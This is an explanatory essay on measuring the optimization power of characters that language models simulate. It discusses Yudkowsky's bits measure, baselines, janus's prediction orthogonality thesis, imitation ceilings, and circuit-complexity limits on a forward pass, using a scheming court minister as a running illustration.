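# How much optimization power a simulated character can exert

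## Simulated characters and how optimization power is measured

A simulated character is a character in a language model's output, and its optimization power is how far it can push events towards its own goal. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and software can use those predictions to generate new text, much of which contains people with goals. The concept of optimization power is older and comes from attempts to measure goal-seeking in any system, including chess programs and people.

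Suppose a model continues a story set at a royal court, where one minister plots to seize the throne, another tries to keep the king on it, and a cook makes dinner. The model has the plotter forge letters and bribe a guard, and has the loyal minister check the seals on the letters. The same network with the same weights (the numbers set by training) produces every line. The two ministers want opposite things and the cook wants neither, so the aims clearly belong to the characters. It is much less clear whether the plotter's cunning belongs to him or to the model, and how cunning he could be.

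### How a model writes a character

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a new token, the network runs once through its fixed stack of layers. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then randomly samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. In *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, Luke Marks (2024) writes this loop as two functions, one that maps the history so far to a distribution over tokens and one that appends the sampled token to the history.

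The model's weights do not change while it writes, so anything a plotting character has decided by page three must either appear in the text or be worked out again from the text on the next forward pass.

The prompt is the text that someone supplies at the start. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out as tokens so that it can use them in later passes. A scaffold is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores notes, runs its tool calls and calls the model repeatedly. Scaffolds greatly affect what a character can do, because a line such as "he sends the letter" can then trigger a program that sends one.

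A simulator is a model trained to predict sequences, viewed as a rule for continuing any text it receives. A simulated character, or simulacrum, is an agent-like pattern in the resulting text. Examples include the plotter and a chess player whose moves the model predicts.

The chat assistant is probably a simulated character too. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, the long first phase of learning to predict text. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a product behaves, then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, someone who chats with an AI system is talking to something roughly like a character in a story the model generates, and questions about the limits of an invented minister also apply to the assistant that answers customers or edits a company's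 code.

### Optimization power in bits

The standard measure comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody were optimizing. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome ranks at least as high as x),

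where P is the probability under the baseline. The less likely it is that chance would do as well, the higher the number.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely plans for taking the throne, ranked without ties, and the minister finds the best one. Only one plan in 1,024 ranks that high, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so the plan scores 10 bits. The second-best plan scores 9, a plan halfway down the list scores 1, and the worst scores 0, since every plan is at least as good. An outcome so good that chance would match it once in a million tries scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The measure uses a logarithm because these shares get very small. Yudkowsky remarks that randomly reshuffling a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries to match Shakespeare, and a trillion is only about 40 bits.

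The goal has to be specified before anyone looks at the outcome. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence of heads and tails, and an observer who then supposes a mind that wanted exactly this sequence can credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to account for the evidence used to establish that there is an optimizer, what it wants and how strong it is. Supposing an optimizer is justified only if it predicts further events well enough to make up for the evidence used. Simulated characters are often easier to measure because the prompt states the goal. This doesn't help an observer who sees only the speeches of a character whom the prompt makes a secret schemer.

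A high score can also come from luck. Among 1,024 ministers who choose their plans at random, one on average will score 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later attempt to refine the idea, therefore defines the optimization power of an action as the average score over the outcomes it may lead to. Suppose that the minister either gets the throne or does not, and that the baseline chance of getting it is 1 in 1,024. Success scores 10 bits and failure 0, so a plot that works half the time scores 5. A minister who picks at random from the ranked list of 1,024 plans still averages about 1.4 bits, so only a score clearly above that is a sign of optimization.

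The formula also uses the ranking alone and leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. If the throne comes first, exile second and execution third, exile scores 0.58 bits. It would score the same if the second-best outcome were a half-share of the throne. The obvious repair is to use utilities, numbers that express how strongly the character prefers one outcome to another, and it turns out to be hard. The follow-up post *Optimisation Measures* (2023) lists six reasonable-looking conditions. The measure should

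- vary continuously
- stay the same when someone multiplies all utilities by a positive constant
- stay the same when someone adds a constant to them all
- be zero when expected utility has not changed
- rise whenever expected utility rises
- average over outcomes in the ordinary linear way.

The post then proves that a measure meeting all six is just expected utility again, on one or another choice of scale.

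Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the same post describes, drops the last condition. It counts the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would yield an equally good expected result, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). By this count, the plot that works half the time scores 4 bits instead of 5, and blind choice scores exactly 0. So there is no single correct number of bits, even when people agree on the goal and the odds. Yudkowsky did not expect exact values for most real problems and offered his measure as an ideal to compare methods against.

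### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline distorts the measurement more than the choice of formula does. The table shows one of the minister's plans, 600 characters long, scored in several ways. The shares in the table are made up, apart from the count of random strings, which can be calculated. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27⁶⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, or about 2²⁸⁵³. For the first row, I assume that 2¹⁵⁰⁰ of them would serve the minister at least as well as the plan.

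| Baseline | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and spaces typed at random | 2¹⁵⁰⁰ in 2²⁸⁵³ | about 1,350 |
| A blind pick from 1,024 workable plans | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Plans by experienced human plotters | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| Other drafts by the same model from the same prompt | 1 in 2 | 1 |

Nearly all of the 1,350 bits in the first row come from the plan being in English. The cook's remarks about soup would score about as high on a ranking of remarks about soup, so this baseline doesn't distinguish a strong character from a weak one. The last row has the opposite problem, because its baseline already includes the model's own ability and leaves almost no optimization to attribute to the minister.

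Yudkowsky noticed that people do something similar. They tend to measure from a base level of intelligence, so a solution that is obvious to them seems probable and they give it no credit, however hard a chimpanzee would find it. He thought this was one reason people could say that AI had made no progress, because they counted only what was above the level of the village idiot.

The baseline should also account for circumstances. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a person's score may reflect the surroundings more than the person. Using different baseline odds for the two places would fix that, but the commenter replied that finding the right odds is then the whole problem. Readers of Yudkowsky's original post had raised a similar worry about wealth and power, which also let people bring about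 unlikely things. A minister who commands the palace guard needs less cunning than a gardener with the same ambition, so a fair comparison has to start from what each could expect to get without trying.

Changing the baseline can reverse which of two characters has the higher average score, even though a better single outcome never scores lower than a worse one under any baseline. Suppose one character always reaches a middling result, and another reaches the best result half the time and the worst otherwise. If the baseline probability is 1 in 2 for a middling result or better and 1 in 1,024 for the best, the first character scores 1 bit and the second averages 5. If those probabilities are 1 in 16 and 1 in 32, the first scores 4 bits and the second averages 2.5.

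Tests of language models mostly report accuracies or win rates, which have baselines even if they are unstated. A correct answer to a four-option question is worth 2 bits relative to random guessing, but almost nothing relative to a reader who knows the subject. Giving two characters the same test with the same scoring at least keeps the baseline the same for both, which is usually the best comparison available.

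### Optimization as recovery from disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without reference to improbability, as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points, even when something disturbs it. His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. A crew building a house is also an optimizing system, since the builders will replace a wall that a vandal removes at night. A satellite is not, because after a push it follows a new orbit.

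Flint contrasts this with Yudkowsky's measure, which is based on how improbable a finished result was. Flint's test is whether the system recovers from disturbances, and a system is stronger the more kinds of disturbance it can absorb and the larger they can be. A ball rolling into a valley is a weak optimizing system, and adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes it stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.

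To apply this test to the court story, a user could interrupt it by writing that the guard has confessed and the gates are shut. If the story keeps heading towards the minister taking the throne after repeated interruptions, the model and the growing text together behave like an optimizing system with that target. If the minister gives up and the story moves on to the harvest, they do not, even if his first plan was ingenious.

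Flint also asks whether a tiny change can give a system a new target and leave its strength intact, a property he calls retargetability. Flipping the sign of a few critical computations in his robot makes it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. A prompt looks like a convenient place for such a change, since a few words turn the plotter into a loyalist. It would take an experiment to find out whether the character is equally strong after the change.

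A single forward pass of a language model is not an optimizing system by Flint's definition. Flint gives a network that identifies faces in one feed-forward evaluation as an example of an AI system that doesn't qualify, and a forward pass is the same general kind of evaluation. Any optimizing in Flint's sense has to happen over many passes, as the model generates text and processes it as input.

Both approaches have a problem specific to fiction, because the model writes both the minister's bribe and the guard's reaction to it. The minister may reach the throne because his plan was good, because plots in stories often succeed, or because the narration happened to leave a gate open, so his success in the text is very weak evidence of power. For the number to mean much, something the model doesn't write has to decide the outcome, such as the rules of chess, a program that runs the code, or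 a person who accepts or rejects the argument.

### The attribution problem

When the outcome lies outside the text, several things may have contributed to it. Suppose the minister is now a character in an agent product, his emails are real, and he has obtained something that would have happened by chance once in 1,024 tries. Those 10 bits may come from the character as the prompt described him, or from the model, which would have written good emails for any character. The scaffold also contributed by keeping his notes, and it may have generated many drafts and sent only the best. The person who received the email contributed too, by doing what it asked.

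Yudkowsky describes a small version of this in Deep Blue, the chess computer. For its programmers, Deep Blue was a one-time optimization effort, but the program itself had to optimize anew in every game. Flint discusses a sharper case from Daniel Filan, who asks whether a person's liver is an optimizer whose goal is a high bank balance, since the person would earn no money without a working liver. Flint rejects the question. He says we can establish that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the liver is necessary to it, but that such systems generally have no clearly defined part that does the optimizing. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

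That is right, and it rules out any neat division of the credit, but we can still change one component and hold the rest fixed. Suppose the minister scores 10 bits with his tools. If the cook replaces him, with the same tools and still scored on the minister's ranking, the score falls to 2 bits. If the minister stays but loses his tools, it falls to 3. Changing the character lowers the score by 8 bits and removing the tools lowers it by 7. These drops add up to 15 bits, more than the original 10. The figures are invented, but the pattern is ordinary because plans and tools each achieve little without the other. Each drop measures the effect of changing one component, but the drops are not shares of the total score.

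Other characters further complicate the calculation. Luke Marks models two optimizers with opposed preferences that act on the same variable. The variable moves by a weighted sum of their pushes, with weights ξ and 1 − ξ, and each optimizer would do better if the other's weight were zero. The loyal minister and the plotter are opposed in this way, although one model writes them both. The plotter can become less effective because the minister has become cleverer, even if the plotter himself has not changed.

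Even the companies that train these systems are uncertain where the border between character and model lies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it is confident that its *persona selection model* captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete. Anthropic leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and agency of its own apart from the characters it simulates. If it does, some of what an assistant achieves would come from the model itself rather than from the Assistant character.

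Much confusion about the power of characters comes from conflating the computation available to a character, the ability it shows and the effect it achieves. The computation available is what the system can use for the character: the layers in each pass, the number of tokens it may write, and the notes and tools it can use. The ability shown is how well the character does at a task under a particular prompt. If the same model does better under another prompt or with another goal, effort is being withheld. The effect achieved is the change in outcomes, which is what the bits measure.

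The three can differ widely. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing either takes the same small effort, but the scores are vastly different. A character can also reason correctly over thousands of tokens and change nothing, because nobody reads the result. So a large effect does not prove that much thinking lay behind it, and the model may be capable of more than a poor performance shows.

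The first question is what limits how strongly a simulated character can push outcomes towards its goal. It could be the computation behind each token, the reasoning the character can write down, the memory it can consult, or the software that turns its words into actions. The second question is whether that limit changes when only the goal changes, so that the same model with the same tools can push harder towards its goal when it simulates a plotter than when it simulates a loyalist.

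## The argument that a character's goal and its power are independent

In 2022 the pseudonymous AI researcher janus wrote that a model whose objective is prediction "can simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives ...", and that this degree is "bounded above but not below by the model's power". janus called this the prediction orthogonality thesis, where "orthogonality" means that a character's goal and its ability can vary independently. If the thesis is right, a good enough model could write a plotter and a loyalist who are equally cunning or equally foolish.

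The words "not below" mean that a better predictor does not have to produce cleverer characters. A model that predicted the court perfectly would have the cook burn the soup as often as a real cook does. janus also limited the thesis to cases where training has actually produced a network that aims at prediction, rather than one that has picked up some other aim.

### The derivation

janus derives the thesis from an older one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, so a brilliant mind could care only about stacking pebbles. janus adds the premise that it is possible in principle to predict agents. The remaining steps are short, and janus leaves them mostly implicit.

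Choose an agent with any goal and any ability, and record its behaviour as a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ. By the chain rule of probability,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of a next token given the earlier ones, which is what a language model estimates. If the model gets every factor right, sampling one token at a time produces each behaviour with the same probability as the agent would. The simulated agent then succeeds as often as the real one and exerts the same number of bits of optimization on average. A model too weak to work out the agent's next move cannot give that move the right probability, so the model's ability sets an upper bound on the character's power.

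Real models get the factors slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that ruins the plan, a plan of 1,000 tokens avoids such an error with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The argument shows that for every agent there could be a model that simulates it, but not that one trained network simulates them all. A given network may be able to simulate only some agents.

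### What "the model's power" can mean

janus does not define the power that sets the upper bound, and the clause changes its meaning with the definition.

The narrowest candidate for a limit on a character's power is what the model can compute in a single forward pass. A character who answers at once, with no written reasoning, cannot give an answer that requires more computation than one pass allows. For some tasks, theorems about circuits make this limit exact. The model has the same number of layers whether the character is a plotter or a cook, so this limit does not depend on the character's goal.

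A character can do more in a long continuation, because it can write down a step and the model can build on it in later passes. janus writes mostly about this case, and argues that it is often best to have a predictor write text that leads to the right answer instead of asking for the answer directly. The limit on the character's power then depends on how much text it may write and on whether such a character would write it. The personality in the prompt therefore affects how much computation the character gets. With the same weights, a soldier who replies in one word gets very little computation, while a scholar who thinks aloud for ten pages gets thousands of passes.

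With a scaffold, the bound depends on more than the model. If the software gives the character a chess engine, the character only needs to know how to consult it to play better chess than any human. Selection helps too. If a program asks the model for 1,024 drafts of a plot and a reliable test picks the best, that draft averages about 10.8 bits measured against single drafts, compared with about 1.4 for one draft. Such a character exceeds "the model's power" if that means the power of the weights. If it means the power of the whole system, the bound is true but nearly uninformative, since no system can do more than it can do.

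### Whether imitation sets a ceiling

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, which suggests that no character can be more capable than the most capable person in the data. That limit would be much lower than the one janus proposed.

A version of the worry is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k experts f₁, …, f_k who all answer the same kinds of question, and a model that imitates them perfectly, as if it picked one of them at random each time. The model's expected reward R is then the average of theirs:

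R(model) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ the largest R(fᵢ).

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the exact imitator never beats the best expert.

Suppose the king has two advisers, and half his questions are legal and half military, each with ten possible answers. The lawyer always gets the legal questions right and guesses blindly at the military ones, and the general does the reverse. Each adviser is right 55% of the time, and so is a model that imitates them exactly. But on every question, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and each of the nine wrong answers 0.05. If the software always takes the most probable answer, the model is right every time.

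The sampling temperature controls this. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and near zero the software almost always picks the top one. Zhang and colleagues show that the effect resembles a majority vote among the experts, which removes mistakes the experts do not share. In their setting, a model can beat its best expert only with this kind of sharpening.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a chosen rating. The networks had 50 million parameters and were not given ratings or board positions. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Much of the gain came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that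 a vote filters out occasional blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not pass 1500, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

The result shows that a model can outperform the best individual it was trained on, at least when those individuals are weak chess players. But a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters make, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that a model trained on grandmasters would play far above them. Sharpening is also a sampler setting and does not depend on the character's goal.

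The theorem assumes that every expert answers every question equally often. Ordinary text violates this assumption, since lawyers, for example, write most law books. If only the lawyer in the example had answered legal questions in the training data, and only the general had answered military ones, an exact imitator would always be right, even without a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Large language models do draw on a wider range of knowledge than any one person has, so a character can have broader knowledge than any single author had.

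### Learning the structure behind the data

janus rejected the ceiling for a more ambitious reason. The most that a model can learn from a dataset, in this view, is not the most capable behaviour in it but the "conditional structure of the universe" that all the examples together imply. Someone who has watched enough bad chess could work out the rules, and the rules determine what good chess would be.

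Decision Transformer, which janus offered as a "supreme counterexample" to the ceiling, is a method for choosing actions by predicting sequences. The training sequences list situations, actions and the total reward still to come at each point. To use the model, the operator enters a high future reward, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it.

One experiment in *Decision Transformer* (2021) does support janus. The researchers made a random network of 20 points with one-way links and trained the model on 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each. When they asked it for the highest possible reward, which meant the shortest route to a goal, it produced routes much shorter than typical walks. But sometimes one of the walks already contained the shortest route, so the model only had to reproduce it. The task is also tiny, with at most 380 one-way links between the 20 points, so the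 walks crossed each link about 26 times on average even if every link existed.

janus went further and claimed that the method had matched the best results in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to earn rewards from a fixed record of past behaviour, although it had trained on random behaviour. A commenter replied that this was untrue. The original paper had used random data only in the toy task, and the commenter's group had since tried it on simulated robots that learn to run and hop. With random data alone, Decision Transformer reached about 4% of the performance it reached with data that included expert behaviour. janus thanked the commenter and promised to correct the post.

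The figure apparently comes from *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), which compared methods of this kind. On its scale, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, so 4% is barely better than random. The score is probably low because the data covers too little. Ten thousand steps can explore a network of 20 points thoroughly, but a robot that moves its joints at random almost never runs, so its record contains almost nothing about what running requires. The laws of motion may be implicit in the record of its falls, but the method did not extract them.

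Emmons and colleagues also found evidence that supports janus's view. In one set of tasks, a four-legged robot must cross a maze, and the data consist largely of partial journeys that have to be joined together. Their model, trained by plain imitation and told the location of the goal, beat every method they tested that was designed to join such pieces. Many researchers had expected plain imitation to fail there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still cautions that these methods may be insufficient if the data contain no high-reward behaviour, or if such behaviour requires combining fragments of different records.

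*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes another problem, which is that these methods can fail when outcomes are partly random. A model asked for the actions that go with success will imitate people who succeeded, and many of them were lucky. Suppose the histories describe 1,000 ministers who wanted the throne. Nine hundred started a hasty revolt, which works one time in ten, and 100 planned patiently, which works half the time. Ninety therefore became king by revolt and 50 by patient planning. A model that continues the story of "a minister who became king" will choose revolt 64% of the time, and its minister will succeed about 24% of the time. That is better than the 14% success rate of all the ministers, but only about half the 50% rate of those who planned patiently.

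Learning the structure behind the data can make a character more capable than the people in it, provided the data cover the relevant situations and the model can separate skill from luck. janus's principle may describe an ideal learner with unlimited data, and the 4% result shows how far a real learner can fall short of it.

### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky (2023) makes another argument against the ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that predicting text, the task OpenAI's GPT language models are trained on, is harder than writing the text was. His simplest example is a list that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can pick 53 and 61 and multiply them, but the model has to factor 3233 to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky grants that GPT will not manage this with large primes, which are far beyond any human's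 ability to factor, but he argues that training would reward a model that could.

Ordinary writing has the same asymmetry. An author may spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict with a fixed number of serial steps for each token. The results section of a scientific paper reports outcomes that perhaps no one could have foreseen. To predict error-prone people well, a model must predict which mistake each person will make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play someone accurately, errors included, without being error-prone herself.

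Several readers disputed Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is mathematically harder than being a human. One objected that this compares a task with a level of ability. Being human also involves prediction, such as predicting what the eyes will see next, and nobody does that perfectly either. How hard a task is depends on how well it must be done. Yudkowsky then endorsed a more modest reading, in which training continues to reward better prediction beyond human ability. That argument is sound, but it is about incentives and doesn't establish how capable training will actually make a model. In 2024 another reader called the question academic because developers had begun to train models on much besides human text.

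The actress analogy is more relevant to simulated characters than the list of primes. An actress who is cleverer than the man she plays still shows only his cleverness, because playing him well means making his mistakes. Similarly, a model might be able to factor large numbers and still write a shepherd who cannot. Yudkowsky's argument supports a higher limit on the power a model could have, but whether any character uses that power depends on the prompt. The list of primes is a special case because the most plausible next token is also the correct answer. In a story about a brilliant minister, the plausible next line is whatever a human author would have had him do.

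### The missing search

Another objection predates OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. The objector imagined asking a language model that had read every medical textbook to cure Alzheimer's disease. The model would produce a plausible account of what people have said about cures. But finding a real cure, the objector argued, would take many logical steps that each narrow down the possibilities, and prediction alone doesn't include this kind of search.

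janus thought the objection important and gave three replies. Large networks may carry out some search internally. They may also learn better concepts than ours, so that an answer which people could reach only by long research is one intuitive step away for the model. And a character can search explicitly in written reasoning, by proposing an idea, checking it and trying another. If ordinary text does not show such reasoning in enough detail, developers can record or construct text that does. janus conceded that the technical difficulties might leave prediction behind other methods.

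The last reply is the strongest, though it relies on the long continuation rather than the single pass. Search also requires testing ideas as well as proposing them, and a character who only writes can check his only against his own opinion. Another commenter observed that nobody would expect a human researcher to cure Alzheimer's without a laboratory, and that a simulated one would need the equivalent, including real experiments. The objection is therefore serious for a character who must answer at once, but much weaker for one whose scaffold can run the experiment and report the result. The original objector later admitted underestimating how useful simulated human reasoning would be.

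### Why the goal might not matter

A character's goal and power could be independent even if the limit on its power is low, because the limit could be the same for every goal. The main reason to believe they are independent is that the goal is in the context, while the knowledge used to pursue it is in the weights. "He wants the throne" takes only a few tokens, and the model can use the same knowledge of seals, guards and forged letters for a plotter or a loyalist. Training doesn't favour either one, because, as janus points out, it rewards the model for accurate predictions and not for the success of the people it predicts.

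In chess, for example, White and Black want opposite results, but a network that predicts both players' moves learns forks and pins that either side can use. Chess data are also balanced between the two sides, because every game has one player of each colour.

Methods that condition on a goal give more direct support. Emmons and colleagues start from the idea that a failed attempt at one goal can be a perfect example of how to reach another. For example, a minister who tried to take the throne and ended up in comfortable exile has shown how to reach comfortable exile. The training procedure relabels each record with an outcome that occurred in it, and the network learns which actions go with which outcome. In one group of tasks, all the data came from random behaviour, yet a small network trained this way was competitive with an earlier method that could gather fresh experience. The same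 weights served many goals. However, every goal in those tasks was a state of the kind that the data contained.

### Why the goal might matter after all

Some goals are rare in human writing, but this may not make a character who has them much less capable. Language lets a model combine familiar parts in new ways, and most prompts that produce sensible behaviour never occurred in training. A minister who wants to steal every left boot in the palace can use ordinary methods of theft, though some other goals require specialised skills.

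To lose on purpose, a chess engine that scores every position can choose the move with the lowest score. Flint calls this kind of small change retargeting. A network that imitates human players assigns moves probabilities instead of scores. Its low-probability moves include both terrible blunders and brilliant sacrifices, so choosing them would not reliably lose. Nearly all its training games come from people who were trying to win and seldom practised forcing an opponent to win.

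A goal can also serve as evidence about the character who has it. janus notes that the ambitious villain who falls through an oversight is a predictable pattern in stories, and adds that accounts of real life contain it too. If s stands for the character's level of skill, the model's behaviour is roughly

P(action | prompt) = Σₛ P(action | goal, s) × P(s | goal, rest of the prompt).

The first factor describes how a character of a given skill pursues the goal, and that pursuit may be equally effective for every goal. The second is the model's guess about how skilled the character is. Suppose a competent character scores 8 bits and an incompetent one 2. If 60% of loyal ministers in the training text are competent but only 30% of plotters are, the loyalist averages 5.6 bits and the plotter 3.8. The gap would disappear if the prompt specified each character's skill, which would mean that it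 came from the model's guess about skill rather than its ability to pursue either goal.

Some goals also give an agent more reason to learn. Someone who wants to rule a country has to understand armies, money and people, unlike someone who wants to stack pebbles. This is a good objection to strict independence for minds in general, but it applies only weakly to simulated characters, because the model did most of its learning before the character appeared. Its weights still hold the knowledge of armies when it writes the pebble-stacker. The difference could grow in a long run with notes and tools, where the would-be ruler keeps gathering information after the pebble-stacker has stopped.

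A system that always serves one goal can store habits for that goal alone, while a system that may receive any goal needs more capacity to store habits for all of them or more computation to work out what to do each time. Emmons and colleagues saw signs of this in their best networks, which were generally larger than those in standard reinforcement learning. They explain that the network must represent the best behaviour as well as behaviour for other goals and lower rewards. A network of limited size presumably devotes more of its capacity to goals that are common in its data.

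Reinforcement learning after pre-training may matter most for current assistants. Developers reward the Assistant's answers, so new skill might become tied to that character instead of being available to all of them. In the standard set-up a penalty of strength β keeps the tuned model close to the original one, and the ideal result is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β).

Janus explained that when the penalty weight β is 1, tuning is equivalent to keeping the original predictor and conditioning it on evidence that the reply is good. The other characters would remain available under other prompts. But janus reported that developers used penalties nearer 0.001. If two replies differ in reward by 0.01, ideal tuning would raise the relative probability of the better one by a factor of about 1.01 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.001. Training stops long before that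 point, so these factors show the direction of the pressure but not its actual effect. Under heavy tuning, the model's objective is no longer prediction alone, so the thesis as janus stated it does not apply. New skills may still spread to every character through the shared weights, so the plotter could use what the Assistant learned about arithmetic.

### Possible characters and equal ones

Bostrom's premise and the chain rule support the claim that, for any given goal, some model and prompt can produce a strong character with that goal. They do not support the claim that a particular model plays characters equally well whatever their goals. People who cite the thesis can easily confuse the two claims. Most arguments against independence apply only to the second.

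The two claims also need different evidence. One strong plotter proves that strong plotters are possible, but a hundred weak ones prove little because, as janus stresses, another prompt might have produced a better one. The claim that a model plays all goals equally well is easier to refute. It is false, at least for the prompts tested, if the same model with the same tools reliably does worse when only the goal changes. The model may be unable to pursue that goal well, or it may be writing such characters as less able, in which case a better prompt could close the gap.

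Seizing a throne may be harder than defending one, so a fair test would give a plotter and a loyalist the same task and change only the reason for doing it. For example, both could have to break the same cipher, the plotter to read the king's letters and the loyalist to read the plotter's.

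## Theorems on what one pass and a chain of tokens can compute

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they require. Its researchers have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, and have shown how much more it can compute with a chain of thought. They do this by replacing the network with a circuit of simple logic gates, which is easier to analyse.

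### One pass as a shallow circuit

An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how long the circuit would take if every gate worked as soon as its inputs were ready. It is the circuit version of serial depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each needs the previous one's result.

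TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of these four gates whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of that length, and each gate may read any number of bits. TC⁰ includes counting, sorting, multiplication and division.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, describes why a forward pass belongs there. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions (attention) and then processes the result. The proof builds a small circuit for each of these operations, using majority gates for the averaging, and joins the circuits of successive layers. If one layer needs a depth of at most k, then 80 layers need at most 80k. This limit holds for any length of text, because a longer text adds positions,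 which make the circuit wider, but doesn't add layers.

A large model does a great deal of computation in few serial steps. Consider a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, excluding attention. Only 80 layer steps happen in sequence. If the model writes a chain of 10,000 tokens, the total rises to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations and the longest possible sequence to 80 × 10,000 = 800,000 layer steps, because each new token can depend on the last layer's output for the token before it. The character benefits from the extra serial steps only if later tokens depend on earlier ones. A chain of 10,000 full stops would add operations but no serial steps, because the tokens are all fixed in advance.

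### Five cups

Suppose the king's conjuror has five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and shuffles them n times. A minister receives the list of shuffles and must name the final order.

The conjuror uses only even permutations, the rearrangements that an even number of two-cup swaps can produce. Half of the 120 possible orders of five cups are even. These 60 even permutations form a group called A₅, and doing one after another always gives an even permutation. If the conjuror picks every shuffle at random, each of the 60 final orders is equally likely, so a minister who guesses is right one time in 60. Relative to guessing, a correct answer is worth log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits.

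The reliable method is to write down the order after every shuffle.

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 2, and places 3 and 4 | B A D C E |
| Move place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1 | D B A C E |
| Swap places 2 and 5, and places 3 and 4 | D E C A B |

Each row combines all the shuffles so far, and mathematicians call such a list a running product. Writing a row takes the minister very little work, because he needs only the row above and the next shuffle. But he needs n rows for n shuffles, and he must finish each row before starting the next.

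Some similar problems have a shortcut. If the conjuror turned the hand of a dial with 60 marks, the minister could add up all the turns at once and take the remainder after dividing by 60, because turns give the same result in any order. The order of shuffles matters, so doing the second shuffle in the table before the first gives A C D B E instead of D B A C E.

The minister could also save time by having helpers combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, all at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of shuffles, so a long enough list needs more rounds than any fixed depth allows. Researchers widely conjecture that no circuit of fixed depth can solve the cups problem for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is not even known whether TC⁰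 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the input length.

### The ceiling of a task

A problem may be too hard for a circuit on some inputs and easy on most, so a bound on accuracy is more useful here than a statement that a problem is unsolvable. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define the ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach:

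ceiling(n; d, s) = the largest value, over circuits C of depth at most d with at most nˢ gates, of P(C answers x correctly).

The probability is over inputs x of length n, drawn from the task's distribution, and over any random bits the circuit uses. The depth d and the exponent s must stay fixed as n grows, because for any single length a large enough circuit could store every answer.

For the cups, He and colleagues show that a shallow circuit's chance of giving the right answer is at most 1/60 plus an amount that shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for every k, so on long lists it does almost no better than guessing. The result depends on the unproved conjecture. The proof starts with the hardest possible list of shuffles and inserts, between each shuffle and the next, a random shuffle followed by its reverse, which cancel out. Merging each original shuffle with the random ones next to it produces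 a list that looks completely random, but whose answer can be used to work out the answer to the original. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, running it on many randomized versions of the hardest list and pooling the results would give the right answer every time, which would contradict the conjecture.

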